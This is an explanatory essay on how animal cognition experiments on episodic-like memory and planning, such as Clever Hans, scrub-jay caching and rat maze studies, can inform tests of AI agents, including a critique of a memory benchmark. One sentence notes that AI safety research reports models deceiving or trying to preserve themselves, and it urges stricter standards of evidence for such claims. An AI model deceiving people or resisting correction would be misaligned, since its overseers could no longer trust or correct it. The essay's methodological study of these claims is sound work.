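# Animal Cognition Experiments as Tests of Memory and Planning in AI Agents

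## What it takes to show that a subject remembers and plans

Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and mental abilities across species, have long asked whether animals other than humans remember particular events in their past and prepare for particular situations in their future. An animal cannot tell an experimenter what it remembers, so researchers arrange situations in which an animal with the ability would act differently from one without it. Since the late 1990s they have developed many such experiments, often with rats, apes and birds that hide food.

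The same question now arises for AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, often a language model with tools. Agents can talk, but what they say is limited evidence of memory, because a model trained on human writing can convincingly describe remembering an event whether or not any information about it has reached the model. So for agents, as for animals, the better evidence is what they do in a well-chosen situation. Whether any of these subjects has conscious experience is a separate question that the experiments do not settle.

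The western scrub-jay, a North American bird of the crow family, caches food (hides it to eat later). In one experiment, a jay spent each morning for several days in one of two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. Then one evening an experimenter gave it whole nuts, and it hid most of them in the room without breakfast. The review *Time in mind* (2026) treats this result as foresight. That may be right, but several other explanations are possible.

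The bird could hide food in that room without any thought of the next day. It may be responding to something present that evening, such as a difference in smell between the rooms. It may be acting out of habit, because hiding food there was rewarded before. Or it may have a fixed tendency to hide food where it has not encountered food, which would spread out its stores and make them harder to rob. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) take this last possibility seriously in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, and mention wild crows that carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them.

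There are also richer explanations. The jay might know, as a general fact, that this room has no breakfast, much as a person knows that a certain shop closes on Mondays. It might remember one particular hungry morning there. Or it might expect to wake up there hungry again and hide the nuts for that reason. More than one of these may be true, but none guarantees the others. Planning requires some information, but general knowledge would serve as well as a remembered morning, so a bird that plans has not shown that it remembers an event. A bird could also remember the hungry morning and do nothing to prepare for the next one.

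### Remembering, knowing and planning

In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, memory of particular events in one's own past, from semantic memory, general knowledge of facts, words and rules. His original definition of episodic memory, quoted in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024), describes a system that stores information about "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space.

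A person can know facts about their past without remembering the events themselves. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, describes a patient, K.C., who suffered a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident at 30. K.C. could still play chess and the organ. He knew that his parents owned a summer cottage, could find it on a map, knew how long the drive took in weekend traffic, and knew that he had spent a lot of time there. But he could not recall anything that had happened to him, there or anywhere else, before the last minute or two. He also could not say what he was going to do later that day, which is one reason psychologists tend to study memory of events and thought about the future together.

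In animals, remembering an event is harder to distinguish from knowing a fact. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) gives the example of a rat that learned the day before to press a lever for food. The rat may know that pressing brings a pellet without remembering that it ever pressed the lever. Detailed knowledge of an event does not show that a subject remembers it either. Zentall knows what happened in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, although he was not there. A person who says that last night's dinner was pizza may remember the meal, or may work it out from knowing that yesterday was Monday and that Monday is pizza night.

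Tulving came to think that his first definition of episodic memory had left out something essential, the conscious experience of going back to an event in one's own past. He also pointed out that a subject can give the same correct response in a memory test with or without conscious recollection. If so, behaviour alone can never establish episodic memory in his later sense, and behaviour is the only evidence we can get from a jay. Researchers therefore speak of "episodic-like" memory, meaning memory of a particular event as shown by behaviour, with no claim about what recalling it is like. Tulving accepted this description of the jays' performance but held that episodic memory proper is probably unique to humans.

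AI researchers have used the term "episodic memory" less carefully than animal researchers. In *Elements of Episodic Memory*, Boyle and Blomkvist observe that the AI field applies it to almost any system that borrows some feature of the human kind. As a result, a reader might think the ability is better established in software than in birds. Boyle and Blomkvist suggest "event memory" instead. "Episodic-like memory" serves the same purpose and has the advantage of holding animals and AI systems to the same behavioural standard.

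Here, planning means choosing an action now because of an expected later situation. Behaviour can serve the future without any such expectation. Young warblers hatched in captivity, for example, set off in the same direction as their parents' population, whatever surroundings they grew up in. If an animal is planning, a change in what it expects should change what it does. Some researchers use a stricter definition. In the 2013 study *Great apes can defer exchange*, planning must aim at a goal unconnected with the animal's present state, so a hungry jay storing food for the next morning, when it will be hungry again, would not qualify. This requirement is sensible for some experiments, but it is better left out of the definition, because a person who packs lunch while hungry is still planning.

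### Clever Hans and the logic of a control

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Hans appeared to add, read and know the calendar. That September a commission of thirteen men set out only to look for trickery and found none, but many people took their report to mean that the horse could think.

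The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans that autumn and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. When he showed the horse number cards that no person present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men had told each other their numbers. In a small memory test, someone told Hans a number or a day of the week while the questioner was away, and the questioner then came back and asked for it. Hans got 2 of 10 right.

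Tests with blinders showed that Hans, the horse, needed to see the person asking the question. Pfungst then found that people were cueing him without knowing it. After asking a question, they leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped.

Arithmetic and cue-reading both predict a right answer when the questioner knows the sum, so more exhibitions in von Osten's courtyard would not have shown which explanation was true. A result multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each, and here that ratio was close to one. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when the questioner doesn't know the answer. A control, in this sense, is a situation in which two explanations predict different behaviour.

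Pfungst mixed tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which the questioner did not. The first kind showed that Hans was willing and able to tap, even in blinders, so unwillingness or discomfort could not explain his failures on the second kind. Some of the early controls let cues through, which shows that an experimenter has to check that a cue has really been removed. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had looked round them. He was right in 72% of those doubtful cases. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal at all. In the calendar test, Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but it turned out that the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew the answers.

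A control rules out only the explanation it was designed to rule out. Amodio and colleagues devised a test in which foresight and the fixed tendency to spread food around predict opposite patterns of hiding. Their jays followed neither pattern and distributed the food roughly evenly, so the question stayed open even though the design was sound. Researchers can also underrate simple explanations. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, complains that animal cognition researchers dismiss learning from reward too quickly, given how much flexible behaviour AI researchers have obtained from it.

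### Where an AI agent holds its past

With an agent, one has to ask first where the information behind a correct answer could have been. There are three places.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. They hold the general knowledge and settled tendencies that the model has picked up from its training text and from rewarded practice. In most agents the weights stay fixed while the agent works, so they don't record recent events. The context window is the text the model can read when it responds, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. Its length is limited, so older text may have to be removed during a long job. The memory store consists of notes or records outside the model, which the agent writes and later retrieves. A note affects the model's responses only if the agent retrieves it into the context window.

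Divisions of this kind are older than language models. Boyle and Blomkvist describe SOAR, an agent design that keeps if-then rules in one memory, the current situation in another, and copies of past situations in a third. The agent can call up a past situation from a partial description. Information can also move between stores, as in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. DQN kept past episodes in a buffer and updated its network by training on random samples from them.

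Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers. On Tuesday, while it is doing another job, one machine rejects its password twice and then accepts it. On Friday someone asks which machine that was. If Tuesday's transcript is still in the context window, the agent only has to find the line. This may be hard in a long transcript, and a failure would be worth knowing about, but the task tests reading. The jay has no transcript, so whatever it uses in the evening it must have remembered from the mornings, when it had no particular reason to think it would need it. To test the agent in the same way, an experimenter has to remove the transcript before Friday and leave only the agent's notes, so that a right answer depends on whether the agent recorded which machine rejected the password.

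An agent with a memory store does not select what to remember if the surrounding software saves every line automatically. SOAR's store of past situations works much like this. Boyle and Blomkvist note that it has no process for giving some content priority over the rest. An agent can still search such a store well or badly, but it deserves no credit for keeping the information. A user who wants to know which machine it was does not care which component kept the fact, so for the user's purposes it seems right to credit the whole system. The report should then say that the claim is about the whole system.

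The jay experiment with two rooms is famous, so a model's training data may well describe it. The model could then use knowledge stored in its weights to put the food in the right room, without remembering any of the mornings in the test.

Tests of planning depend less than tests of memory on what information the agent has in view. An agent may read in its log that a room was empty on each of the last three mornings, and stock the room tonight because it expects the same tomorrow. This is planning by the definition above, even if the log was complete. But if the log also contains an instruction to stock the room, or a record of an earlier occasion when stocking it earned a reward, the agent could get the right result without planning, by obeying the instruction or copying the earlier action.

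### Attributing too much and attributing too little

Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to attribute too much ability to a subject or too little. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, argue that animal researchers have made both mistakes and that AI researchers are repeating them. After Hans, they give image recognition as an example of attributing too much. Neural networks that rivalled people at naming objects in photographs failed when someone altered the pictures too slightly for people to notice. The networks had been relying mostly on textures and other surface features.

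The same worry applies to AI safety research, where people report that models deceive or try to preserve themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in that field, recommends defining words like "deceive" by observable criteria and avoiding talk of intent without evidence about the model's internal mechanism. It also recommends negative controls, which are cases that share the surface features of the behaviour but should not count as instances of it. A negative control for planning could be a task that mentions tomorrow but where nothing needs saving. If an agent saves things anyway, it is probably responding to the word "tomorrow".

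A subject can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Psychologists once concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, because they failed when an experimenter moved the object inside a container, but the dogs were following the container. Gibbons did badly at raking in food with a stick that lay on the ground. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) explains that gibbons live in trees and have hands badly shaped for picking things up off a flat surface. When the objects were at shoulder height, gibbons did as well as other apes. Similarly, earlier language models made mistakes on large sums partly because they read text in chunks called tokens, which can split a long number in awkward places. Grouping the digits from right to left greatly improved their arithmetic.

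*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what the subject manages to do on a given occasion. Comparisons between humans and models are also often unequal, as when human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

Boyle and Brown conclude that a failure shows that an ability is absent only if we can be confident that the subject would have used the ability if it had it. Someone determined to believe in an ability can therefore excuse every failure. But when an excuse turned out to be right, the people who offered it had blamed a particular obstacle, and so could predict that performance would improve once somebody removed it. This applies Pfungst's logic to a failure. If an agent loses track of Tuesday's machine and its defenders blame the format of the question, they can change the format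 and see whether the agent does better.

It also helps to give people the same test. Davies and Clayton point out that people sometimes fail episodic-like memory tasks altogether, even though nobody doubts that they have episodic memory.

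## Remembering what was hidden, where and how long ago

Western scrub-jays hide both nuts and insect larvae, but the larvae rot. A jay that returns after several days should leave the larvae and dig up the nuts, which are still edible. To do this, it must know where each food is and how old it is. In 1998 the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson turned this problem into an experiment, and most research on episodic-like memory in animals builds on it.

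### Waxworms and peanuts

The jays hid food in ice-cube trays filled with sand. Lego bricks made each tray look different, and every trial used a new one, so the birds could not learn over many trials that a particular spot was good. At the start of a trial, a clear cover closed off one half of the tray, and the jay had 15 minutes to hide food from a bowl of either peanuts or waxworms (moth larvae, which jays prefer). Five days later, it got the same tray with the other half open and a bowl of the other food. Four hours after that, it could search both halves.

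If the jay had hidden peanuts first and worms second, the worms had been hidden for 4 hours when it came to search, and were still fresh. If it had hidden the worms first, they had been there for 124 hours. One group of birds had learned from at least four pairs of earlier trials that worms were fresh after the short interval and rotten after the long one. In the test, four of the five birds in this group searched the worm side first after 4 hours, and all five went to the peanut side first when the worms had been hidden for 124 hours.

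A second group had the same trials, except that the experimenters always replaced the old worms with fresh ones before the birds returned. These birds never saw a rotten worm, and in the test they all went to the worm side first after either interval. For a third group, the experimenters removed the worms on the long training trials. This had a weaker effect, with 29% of the birds trying the peanut side first after 124 hours.

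A jay in the first group had to use information about what it had hidden, where, and how long ago. Zentall argues that the "what" and the "where" prove little by themselves, since a rat can learn by ordinary association that the left lever gives water and the right lever gives food. Most of the later debate has therefore been about the "how long ago".

### What each control removes

A jay might smell the rotten worms or notice where the sand had been disturbed, so the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand before the test. With no food in the tray, the jay also could not learn during the test which side was rewarded. To avoid the kind of mistake people made with Clever Hans, the observers who scored the searches did not know which food the bird had hidden at which time.

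The intervals of 4 and 124 hours differ by exactly five days, so the jays hid food and searched for it at the same times of day on both kinds of trial. They therefore could not pass by learning to look for worms in the morning and peanuts in the afternoon.

The test trials also kept the jays from using the tray's familiarity as a cue. If a jay hid both foods in one session and came back either soon or much later, it could search for worms when the tray looked familiar and for nuts when it didn't. In the test trials, the two hiding sessions were five days apart and the jay had always last seen the tray four hours earlier, so it could not judge the worms' age by the tray's familiarity. In a later, tighter version, the jays hid one food one day and the other the next morning, then searched that afternoon. Only the order of the foods differed between trials, and the birds still chose correctly.

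The birds that never saw a rotten worm were a control for forgetting. If jays simply forgot where they hid worms sooner than where they hid peanuts, this group should also have abandoned the worm side after 124 hours, and it didn't. These birds did search the worm side less often after the long interval than after the short one, so some forgetting is likely, but too little to explain the other birds' switch.

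De Kort and colleagues used food that improves over time as another test of whether forgetting explains the jays' behavior. Boyle and Brown report that jays can learn to search for waxworms after a long interval but not after a short one. A bird whose memory of the worms was fading would do the opposite. The result also makes it unlikely that the jays were following an inborn rule that larvae go bad.

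Another objection is that the jays had only learned a simple rule, to take worms after a short time and nuts after a long one. Researchers answered it by adding a third food and a third interval, which made six combinations, and the jays adjusted to each. Even if the jays did use such a rule, they would still have to know where the worms were and how much time had passed. The rule would replace only their general knowledge about rotting, which nobody had counted as memory of an event.

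### Content, structure and flexibility

Clayton and her colleagues later proposed three criteria for episodic-like memory, which Davies and Clayton restate. The memory's content must include what happened, where and when. Its structure must join these into a single representation. It must also be flexible, meaning that the animal stores the information in a form it can use in different ways.

A memory fails the criterion of structure if it links place to food and food to time, but doesn't link place to time directly. Suppose a jay with such a memory hides worms on the left on Monday and on the right on Thursday. It would remember the worms, both places and both days, but couldn't tell which worms were older. Real jays can tell which were hidden first, even when the food in both places is the same.

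The best evidence for flexibility comes from jays that hid crickets. They had learned that crickets are good after one day and bad after four, and they extended this to the intervals in between without further training. While some of the jays' crickets were still hidden, the experimenters let them discover that crickets from elsewhere had decayed sooner than expected. When the jays returned to their own stores, they reversed their preference and avoided crickets they would otherwise have dug up, but they still searched for food they had hidden recently.

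Nothing had happened to those stores in the meantime. If a jay had decided when to come back at the moment it hid the food, it would have kept to that decision. These birds seem instead to have kept information about the hiding and combined it with a fact they learned later. This is perhaps the most impressive result in the series, but a computer model now reproduces the main jay findings, so they may not require anything like human recollection.

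Few other species have faced tests this demanding. Davies and Clayton list what-where-when studies of other birds, rodents, primates, dogs and cephalopods, and note that most of these studies test only the content of memory.

### Has the memory simply faded?

Suddendorf and Busby, in *Mental time travel in animals?*, cautioned that such data are not convincing evidence that animals mentally revisit the past. Suddendorf and Corballis later offered a simpler account, which Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) describe and try to test in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*. On this account, jays may form an especially strong memory of where waxworms are because they like them so much. The memory is still accurate after a few hours, so they go to the worms, but after several days it has faded and they search more or less at random. With only two places to search, they would then choose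 the peanuts half the time.

This fits the 1998 results poorly. Random searching would send about half the birds to the peanut side, but all five went there, which would happen by chance about once in 32. It fits the experiment with improving food even worse. But with only two places, avoiding one looks the same as choosing the other, and jays rarely refuse to search.

Worsfold and colleagues therefore gave their jays four trays. The birds hid waxworms in one and pine nuts in another, while the other two stayed covered but visible. After 4 or 76 hours, the birds could search all four. If their memory had merely faded, they should have spread their searches over every tray after 76 hours, whereas if they remembered, they should have switched from the worm tray to the nut tray.

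Eleven jays started and only four finished, mostly because the others would not hide both foods or stopped hiding food in the trays. Each of the four had one test at each interval. With only four birds, the paired test used cannot give a p-value below 0.068, however consistent the birds are. The comparison between trays with and without hidden food gave exactly that value. A different test of the first three minutes gave p = 0.046 for the preference for trays that had held food.

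So the birds probably remembered which trays they had used, but it is less clear that they switched from worms to nuts. After 4 hours, all four searched the worm tray first, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to trays they had never used. Including four more birds that completed only the long test, three went first to the nuts, two to the worms and three to unused trays. Random choice would give two, two and four on average, so these first choices fit the fading-memory account fairly well.

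Other measures give more support to the idea that the jays remembered what they had hidden, where and how long ago. The researchers separated "pokes", in which a bird drives its beak into one spot, from "swipes", in which it drags an open beak across the surface. Pokes, which are plausibly attempts to get at a particular item, showed a significant interaction between tray and interval (p = 0.008), while swipes did not. But the effect was mainly a strong preference for worms after the short interval, which both accounts predict.

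Accuracy within a tray is more informative, because each tray had 14 compartments and the jays did not fill all of them. After 4 hours, 40% of searches in the nut tray were in compartments where the bird had stored food, and after 76 hours, 59% were. In the worm tray, accuracy fell from 54% to 24% over the same period. A general fading of memory would not make the birds more accurate about nuts. However, the interaction between food type and delay just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the birds varied widely.

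Unlike in the 1998 experiment, these jays hid both foods in consecutive sessions, so everything in the compartment was equally old. A bird could therefore choose between worms and nuts by how long ago its last visit seemed, without knowing the age of any particular store. Together with the earlier experiments, the new results make fading memory an unlikely explanation of the jays' behaviour, but most of the evidence against it comes from the earlier experiments.

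### "When" and "how long ago"

A fading memory could also help a jay, because if it weakens at a steady rate, its strength indicates its age. Roberts and colleagues (2008, quoted in Bownds, 2008) argued that animals in these experiments may not remember when something happened, and may only keep track of how long ago it was, using an internal timer, their daily rhythm, their own behaviour or the strength of the memory. Experiments usually don't separate remembering when an event happened from tracking how long ago it was. De Kort's jays do not show which of these the birds do, since a bird could learn to search for worms when its memory of them has become weak.

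Crystal's *Animal Models of Episodic Memory* reviews the clearest attempt to separate "when" from "how long ago", which used rats. Babb and Crystal first adapted the jay experiment to an eight-arm maze. A rat found ordinary food in some arms and chocolate in one, and later returned to the maze. The chocolate arm refilled after one delay but not after another, for example after six hours but not after one. The rats learned to go back to it more often after the delay that refilled it. Roberts and colleagues objected that a rat could do this by returning to the chocolate arm whenever its memory had faded to the usual level.

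Zhou and Crystal (2009) responded by keeping the delay constant. The rats visited the maze at either 7 a.m. or 1 p.m. and returned about two minutes later. For some rats the chocolate refilled only in morning sessions, and for others only in afternoon sessions. Since the memory was always about two minutes old, the rats could not use its strength to predict a refill. They still returned to the chocolate arm more often when it was about to refill.

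The rats might have been timing the interval since the lights came on, which was longer in the afternoon. In a second experiment, the lights came on six hours early, so the interval before a morning session was as long as it usually was before an afternoon session. The rats still behaved as they normally did in the morning.

The rats could also have based their choice on the time of the second visit, without remembering when they had found the chocolate. Zhou and Crystal moved the second visit to seven hours after the first, at times of day when the rats had never been tested, and the rats still did well. Finally, they made the times of the two visits conflict. The rats found chocolate at 1 p.m., the usual time of a late first visit, and returned at 2 p.m., previously the time of the second visit in an early session. They chose according to the time of the first visit.

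This is good evidence that the time of day of the first visit influenced the rats' later choice. But the rats may not have retrieved that time when they chose. A rat that has learned the schedule knows, when it finds chocolate in the morning, that the arm will refill. It could decide then to go back, and later remember only that decision. Davies and Clayton describe this problem for any memory test that an animal can anticipate. The jay experiments are less open to it because, as Worsfold and colleagues point out, a jay hiding food could not know how long it would be away. Unlike the rat experiments, though, the jay experiments do not deal with the possibility that the animals relied on memory strength.

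### Chimpanzees that found food without remembering

Apes have been harder to test than jays. In an earlier study, three species of great ape chose a perishable food after a short delay and a lasting one after a long delay, but the study used only two foods and two delays. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards* (Dekleva, Dufour and colleagues, 2011) used three foods and three delays. The chimpanzees watched a researcher put two foods into two of four distinctly coloured cup holders, then pointed to one holder after 15 minutes, one hour or five hours. Red pepper, the less preferred food, was always still there. Apple sauce was gone after one hour and yoghurt after five hours for seven of the nine animals, while all the foods remained for the other two.

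All nine chimpanzees failed. They did not choose their preferred food, or even a holder with any food in it, more often than chance. They failed even after only 15 minutes, although in training they had reliably pointed to the better food straight after seeing it hidden. The failure is therefore weak evidence about memory for time, because the animals had already lost track of what was where. Dekleva and colleagues suspect that the task was too complicated. It may also matter that jays hide the food themselves, whereas the chimpanzees watched someone else do it.

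In the second half of the study, however, the chimpanzees favoured the locations where they had found more food in the first half, and the researchers showed that this was not just persistence in earlier choices. The habit earned them a fair amount of food, so anyone who counted only the rewards might have concluded that they remembered something about each trial. Working out how well a subject could score without remembering anything, before running a memory test, would help avoid this mistake.

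### A scrub-jay test for agents

The same problem comes up in the most direct adaptation of the jay experiments to AI agents. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, start from a practical difficulty. An agent that works with someone for weeks collects notes, some of which soon become false. A person's profession may hold for years, while the room for this morning's meeting is useless by the afternoon. Their memory store, ScrubJay-MEM, gives each note a timestamp, a perishability π between 0 and 1, and a time horizon τ. The usefulness of a note of age t is then

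U = V × exp(−π × t / τ),

where V is its starting value. When an agent searches its notes, U counts towards the ranking, along with how well the note's content and context match the question.

When the agent stores a note, a language model is prompted to label it factual, procedural, task-specific or ephemeral, and to set π and τ. If this fails, a list of keywords determines the two values. For example, a note containing "today" gets π = 0.9 and a horizon of two hours, while a note with no keyword gets π of about 0.1 and a horizon of 45 days. At the jays' short interval of 4 hours, the first note keeps about 17% of its value. At 124 hours, the first note has essentially no value left, while the second still has 99%.

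To test the system, Bhandari and colleagues built the Temporal Generalization Test. It has 1,320 questions and 20 sets of 96 invented notes about people, divided evenly among four classes from ephemeral to stable. The questions come at five intervals after the note, measured in working sessions. Two of the intervals, 8–12 sessions and 40–60 sessions, count as "unseen", by analogy with the intermediate intervals in the cricket experiments. A second language model judges whether each answer gives the right fact and correctly treats it as current or out of date.

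The main measure, the generalisation gap, compares accuracy at 8–12 sessions with accuracy at the intervals on either side. ScrubJay-MEM scored +0.108. Three simpler retrieval systems, including one that favoured recent notes of every kind, scored between −0.022 and −0.054. Removing the decay from ScrubJay-MEM lowered its score to +0.019. The researchers conclude that decay rates suited to each kind of note let the system generalise to new intervals.

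The numbers do not support this well. Bhandari and colleagues treat a positive gap as good, but their printed formula (accuracy at 3–5 sessions, plus accuracy at 20–25, minus twice accuracy at 8–12) is positive when accuracy at the unseen interval, 8–12 sessions, is lower than the average of the other two. Their description of the accuracy curves suggests that the sign is wrong in the formula but right in the scores. Even so, a keyword-search baseline scored +0.039, although they describe every such baseline as negative. A random control scored +0.071, and a language model with no access to the notes scored +0.181, the highest of all. Bhandari and colleagues dismiss the last score as an artefact of low accuracy, but ScrubJay-MEM's overall accuracy was even lower (37.1%, compared with 44.4% for that model), so its score could be an artefact too.

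Chance may explain much of the difference. The middle interval had 240 questions. Treating them as independent, with accuracy near 37%, gives the gap a standard error of about 0.075, so the gap of +0.108 is less than 1.5 standard errors from zero. The researchers ran the test with a single random seed. Removing the decay changed overall accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points.

On a separate score for recognising out-of-date notes, ScrubJay-MEM got 82.3%, below the random control's 84.1%. Bhandari and colleagues also calculate that treating every note as still valid would give a combined accuracy of 63.6%, and write that no system deserves credit for scoring lower than this. ScrubJay-MEM's combined accuracy was lower. The only system to score higher, at 67.2%, was a language model that saw the age of each retrieved note and had instructions about how long different kinds of note stay valid.

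Even with cleaner results, the test could not have matched the jay experiments, because its four classes of notes amount to only two when judging age. According to the appendix on the test's construction, ephemeral and session-specific notes count as valid at the first two intervals and out of date at the other three, while the two longer-lasting classes count as valid throughout. A system therefore needs only to tell short-lived notes from lasting ones, and more than five sessions from fewer. Critics suspected the jays of using the same simple rule before researchers added a third food.

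The exceptions to the schedule make the problem worse. To stop systems from assuming that recent notes are always valid, Bhandari and colleagues marked some ephemeral notes as already expired at the two shortest intervals. Other ephemeral notes of the same age remained valid, and the description doesn't explain how a system could tell them apart. Every note's tag also includes an identifier for its type, which could reveal its class. The researchers did find and correct other problems, such as questions that contained their own answers (8.7% in an early version).

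Calling two of the five intervals "unseen" also means little here. The jays had learned how crickets decay from particular intervals, so an interval in between was new to them. ScrubJay-MEM got its decay rates from a language model's general knowledge or a list of keywords, not from the other intervals, so all five were equally new to it.

### What a stricter version would withhold

The test currently gives the agent the two pieces of information that the jays had to supply themselves. The agent can read a note's age from its timestamp, and it can work out from the wording how long such a note lasts because the model already knows about meetings and professions. A jay in the same position would find each tray labelled with a date and a use-by time. An agent that can't choose well from such labels will cause trouble, but choosing well from them doesn't require any memory for time.

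Withholding the decay rates from the agent is more important. An experimenter could invent two kinds of access code with uninformative names and let the agent discover through use that one kind stops working after about three days. For half the agents, the other kind would expire, so general knowledge in the weights could not help. A comparison group, equivalent to the jays that never saw a rotten worm, would find that both kinds always work. If those agents also abandoned the older codes, the cause would be something other than learning about expiry.

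Timestamps are a harder case. An agent can fairly read a date, since people use calendars and an agent at work normally has a clock. Only the timestamps that the software adds automatically are a problem. As in the server password example, a fairer test would remove these along with the old transcript, but leave the agent its own notes and a clock. The experimenter would also have to vary the delay unpredictably, so that the agent could not write "use this one" in advance and follow that note later.

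During the test, the agent should not learn whether a code worked, since it could otherwise try them all. Some codes should start working only after a delay, as de Kort's worms became worth digging up only later. Many memory stores rank recent notes above old ones, so an agent that merely failed to retrieve old codes would seem to know that they had expired. With codes that start working later, the same bias would lead it to the wrong choice.

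The cricket experiment suggests that, after storing its codes, the agent could also learn from an unrelated job that one kind now expires after a day. An agent that had recorded the date and kind of each code could work out which of its own were affected, but one that had recorded only "good until Friday" would still treat an expired code as valid. ScrubJay-MEM has a component that revises the perishability of old notes when new information arrives, but Bhandari and colleagues did not test its contribution separately.

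## Asking about details the subject had no reason to remember

A rat that decides in advance to return to the chocolate arm already knows what to do when the test begins, so it doesn't need to recall the event. The same is true of an agent that notes only "good until Friday".

In *Coding of stimuli by animals*, Zentall (2010) imagines asking a friend one morning what he had for dinner the night before. The friend thinks for a few seconds and says "Spaghetti." If the same question came every morning, he might look at his chicken one evening and tell himself to say "chicken" the next morning. He would then give the right answer without thinking back to the meal. Zentall answers the objection that this preparation is itself impressive planning by suggesting that, after enough repetitions, the question alone might bring up the answer by association.

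Some evidence suggests that animals store what they intend to do. Cook, Brown and Riley let rats collect food in a maze with 12 arms and interrupted them for 15 minutes. A later interruption gives a rat more to remember if it keeps track of the arms it has visited, but less if it keeps track of the arms it still has to visit. Errors rose as the interruption moved from the second arm to the sixth, then fell as it moved to the tenth, as if the rats remembered whichever list was shorter. This result depends on how one corrects for the number of possible errors, which grows as the rat visits more arms. Zentall's group found a similar pattern in pigeons, but it disappeared when they made the birds peck the keys in a random order and then offered only two choices.

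Whether or not animals often do this, an experimenter can prevent it by asking about a detail the subject had no reason to think it would need. The subject then encodes the detail incidentally, and the question is unexpected. Expectation affects memory. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* (Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which children and great apes did better when they knew the information might be useful later.

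### Teaching a pigeon the question

Researchers can't test an animal with a surprise question unless it already understands the question. Zentall and his colleagues therefore taught pigeons to answer a question in one task, gave them a different task, and then unexpectedly asked the question at the end of the second task.

In the first task, the pigeon had to peck when it saw vertical lines and refrain from pecking for four seconds when it saw horizontal lines. A red and a green light then came on. Choosing red brought food if the bird had pecked, and choosing green brought food if it had not, so its choice could show whether it remembered pecking. In the second task, food always followed a yellow light and never followed a blue one, whatever the bird did. Pigeons tend to peck at a light that comes before food, and these pigeons pecked at the yellow one. On occasional probe trials, the red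 and green lights came on after the yellow or blue light, and the birds chose according to whether they had pecked. They also tended to choose red after pecking at a circle they had never seen before, and green when no circle had appeared.

In 1979, Maki had tested whether pigeons could report if they had just eaten, which is closer to the question about dinner. His birds learned to choose red after food and green after no food. Separately, they learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. Zentall reports that when the red and green lights unexpectedly followed this second task, the birds chose correctly more than 66% of the time. On some probes, Maki reversed the outcomes, so that food followed the horizontal lines, and accuracy rose above 80%.

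Zentall suggests that the surprising outcome was more memorable. The reversed probes are also better evidence of memory. On an ordinary probe, a bird could choose red because vertical lines made it expect food, without remembering whether food had come. On a reversed probe, that expectation would lead it to the wrong light.

Singer and Zentall then asked pigeons where they had pecked. The birds first learned to report whether a light they had pecked was on the left or the right. Between the peck and the report, they had to peck a triangle in the middle, so that they could not answer by staying on one side. In the second task, they chose between vertical and horizontal lines according to a colour, and the side the correct lines appeared on did not matter. On surprise probes, they reported the side correctly more than 71% of the time. The triangle had appeared only in the first task and on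 probes, so the birds might have taken it as a cue to note the side while they still could. In a follow-up, every trial of the second task included a peck in the middle, and accuracy was just over 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

All of these experiments share a weakness. The first task taught the pigeons that their own pecks, or their last meal, would soon matter, so they may have kept tracking these things out of habit during the second task. If so, the question was unexpected, but the encoding was not really incidental.

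### Empty arms and scented lids

Zhou, Hohmann and Crystal adapted the design for rats in 2012. They used five arms of an eight-arm maze for foraging and the other three, which formed a T, to teach the rats to report whether they had just found food. In the T, a rat entered the stem and found either six pellets or nothing. If there was food in the stem, some rats could get six more pellets by turning left, and if there was none, they could get six by turning right. The directions were reversed for the other rats. In the foraging task, a rat collected a pellet from each of three arms and could then look for more in all five.

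In one kind of surprise trial, the rat foraged in three arms and then, instead of foraging further, faced the left and right arms of the T. In another, the three foraging arms were empty. Each of the ten rats had each kind of trial once, and Crystal reports that they turned the correct way about as often as in their T-maze training.

The researchers then infused lidocaine, an anaesthetic, into part of the hippocampus, a brain region on which human episodic memory depends. This made 15 rats worse at the unexpected question after finding empty arms, but not at the expected one. To make the comparison fair, the expected question also began with an empty arm in an unusual position. We would predict this result if the rats answered the expected question with a ready-made turn and the unexpected one by remembering. But the memory may not have been episodic-like. Kunčická and colleagues point out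 that rats also need the hippocampus to find a hidden platform in a water maze, which psychologists do not usually count as episodic-like memory. Because the researchers gave the drug before the rats explored the arms, it could also have disrupted storage of the memory, retrieval or both.

A rat that has just eaten may still have a taste in its mouth, so it could answer a question about food without remembering the meal. Sato (2021), in *Episodic-like memory of rats as retrospective retrieval of incidentally encoded locations*, avoided this problem by unexpectedly asking rats which of two levers they had pressed. The rats tended to choose the correct one.

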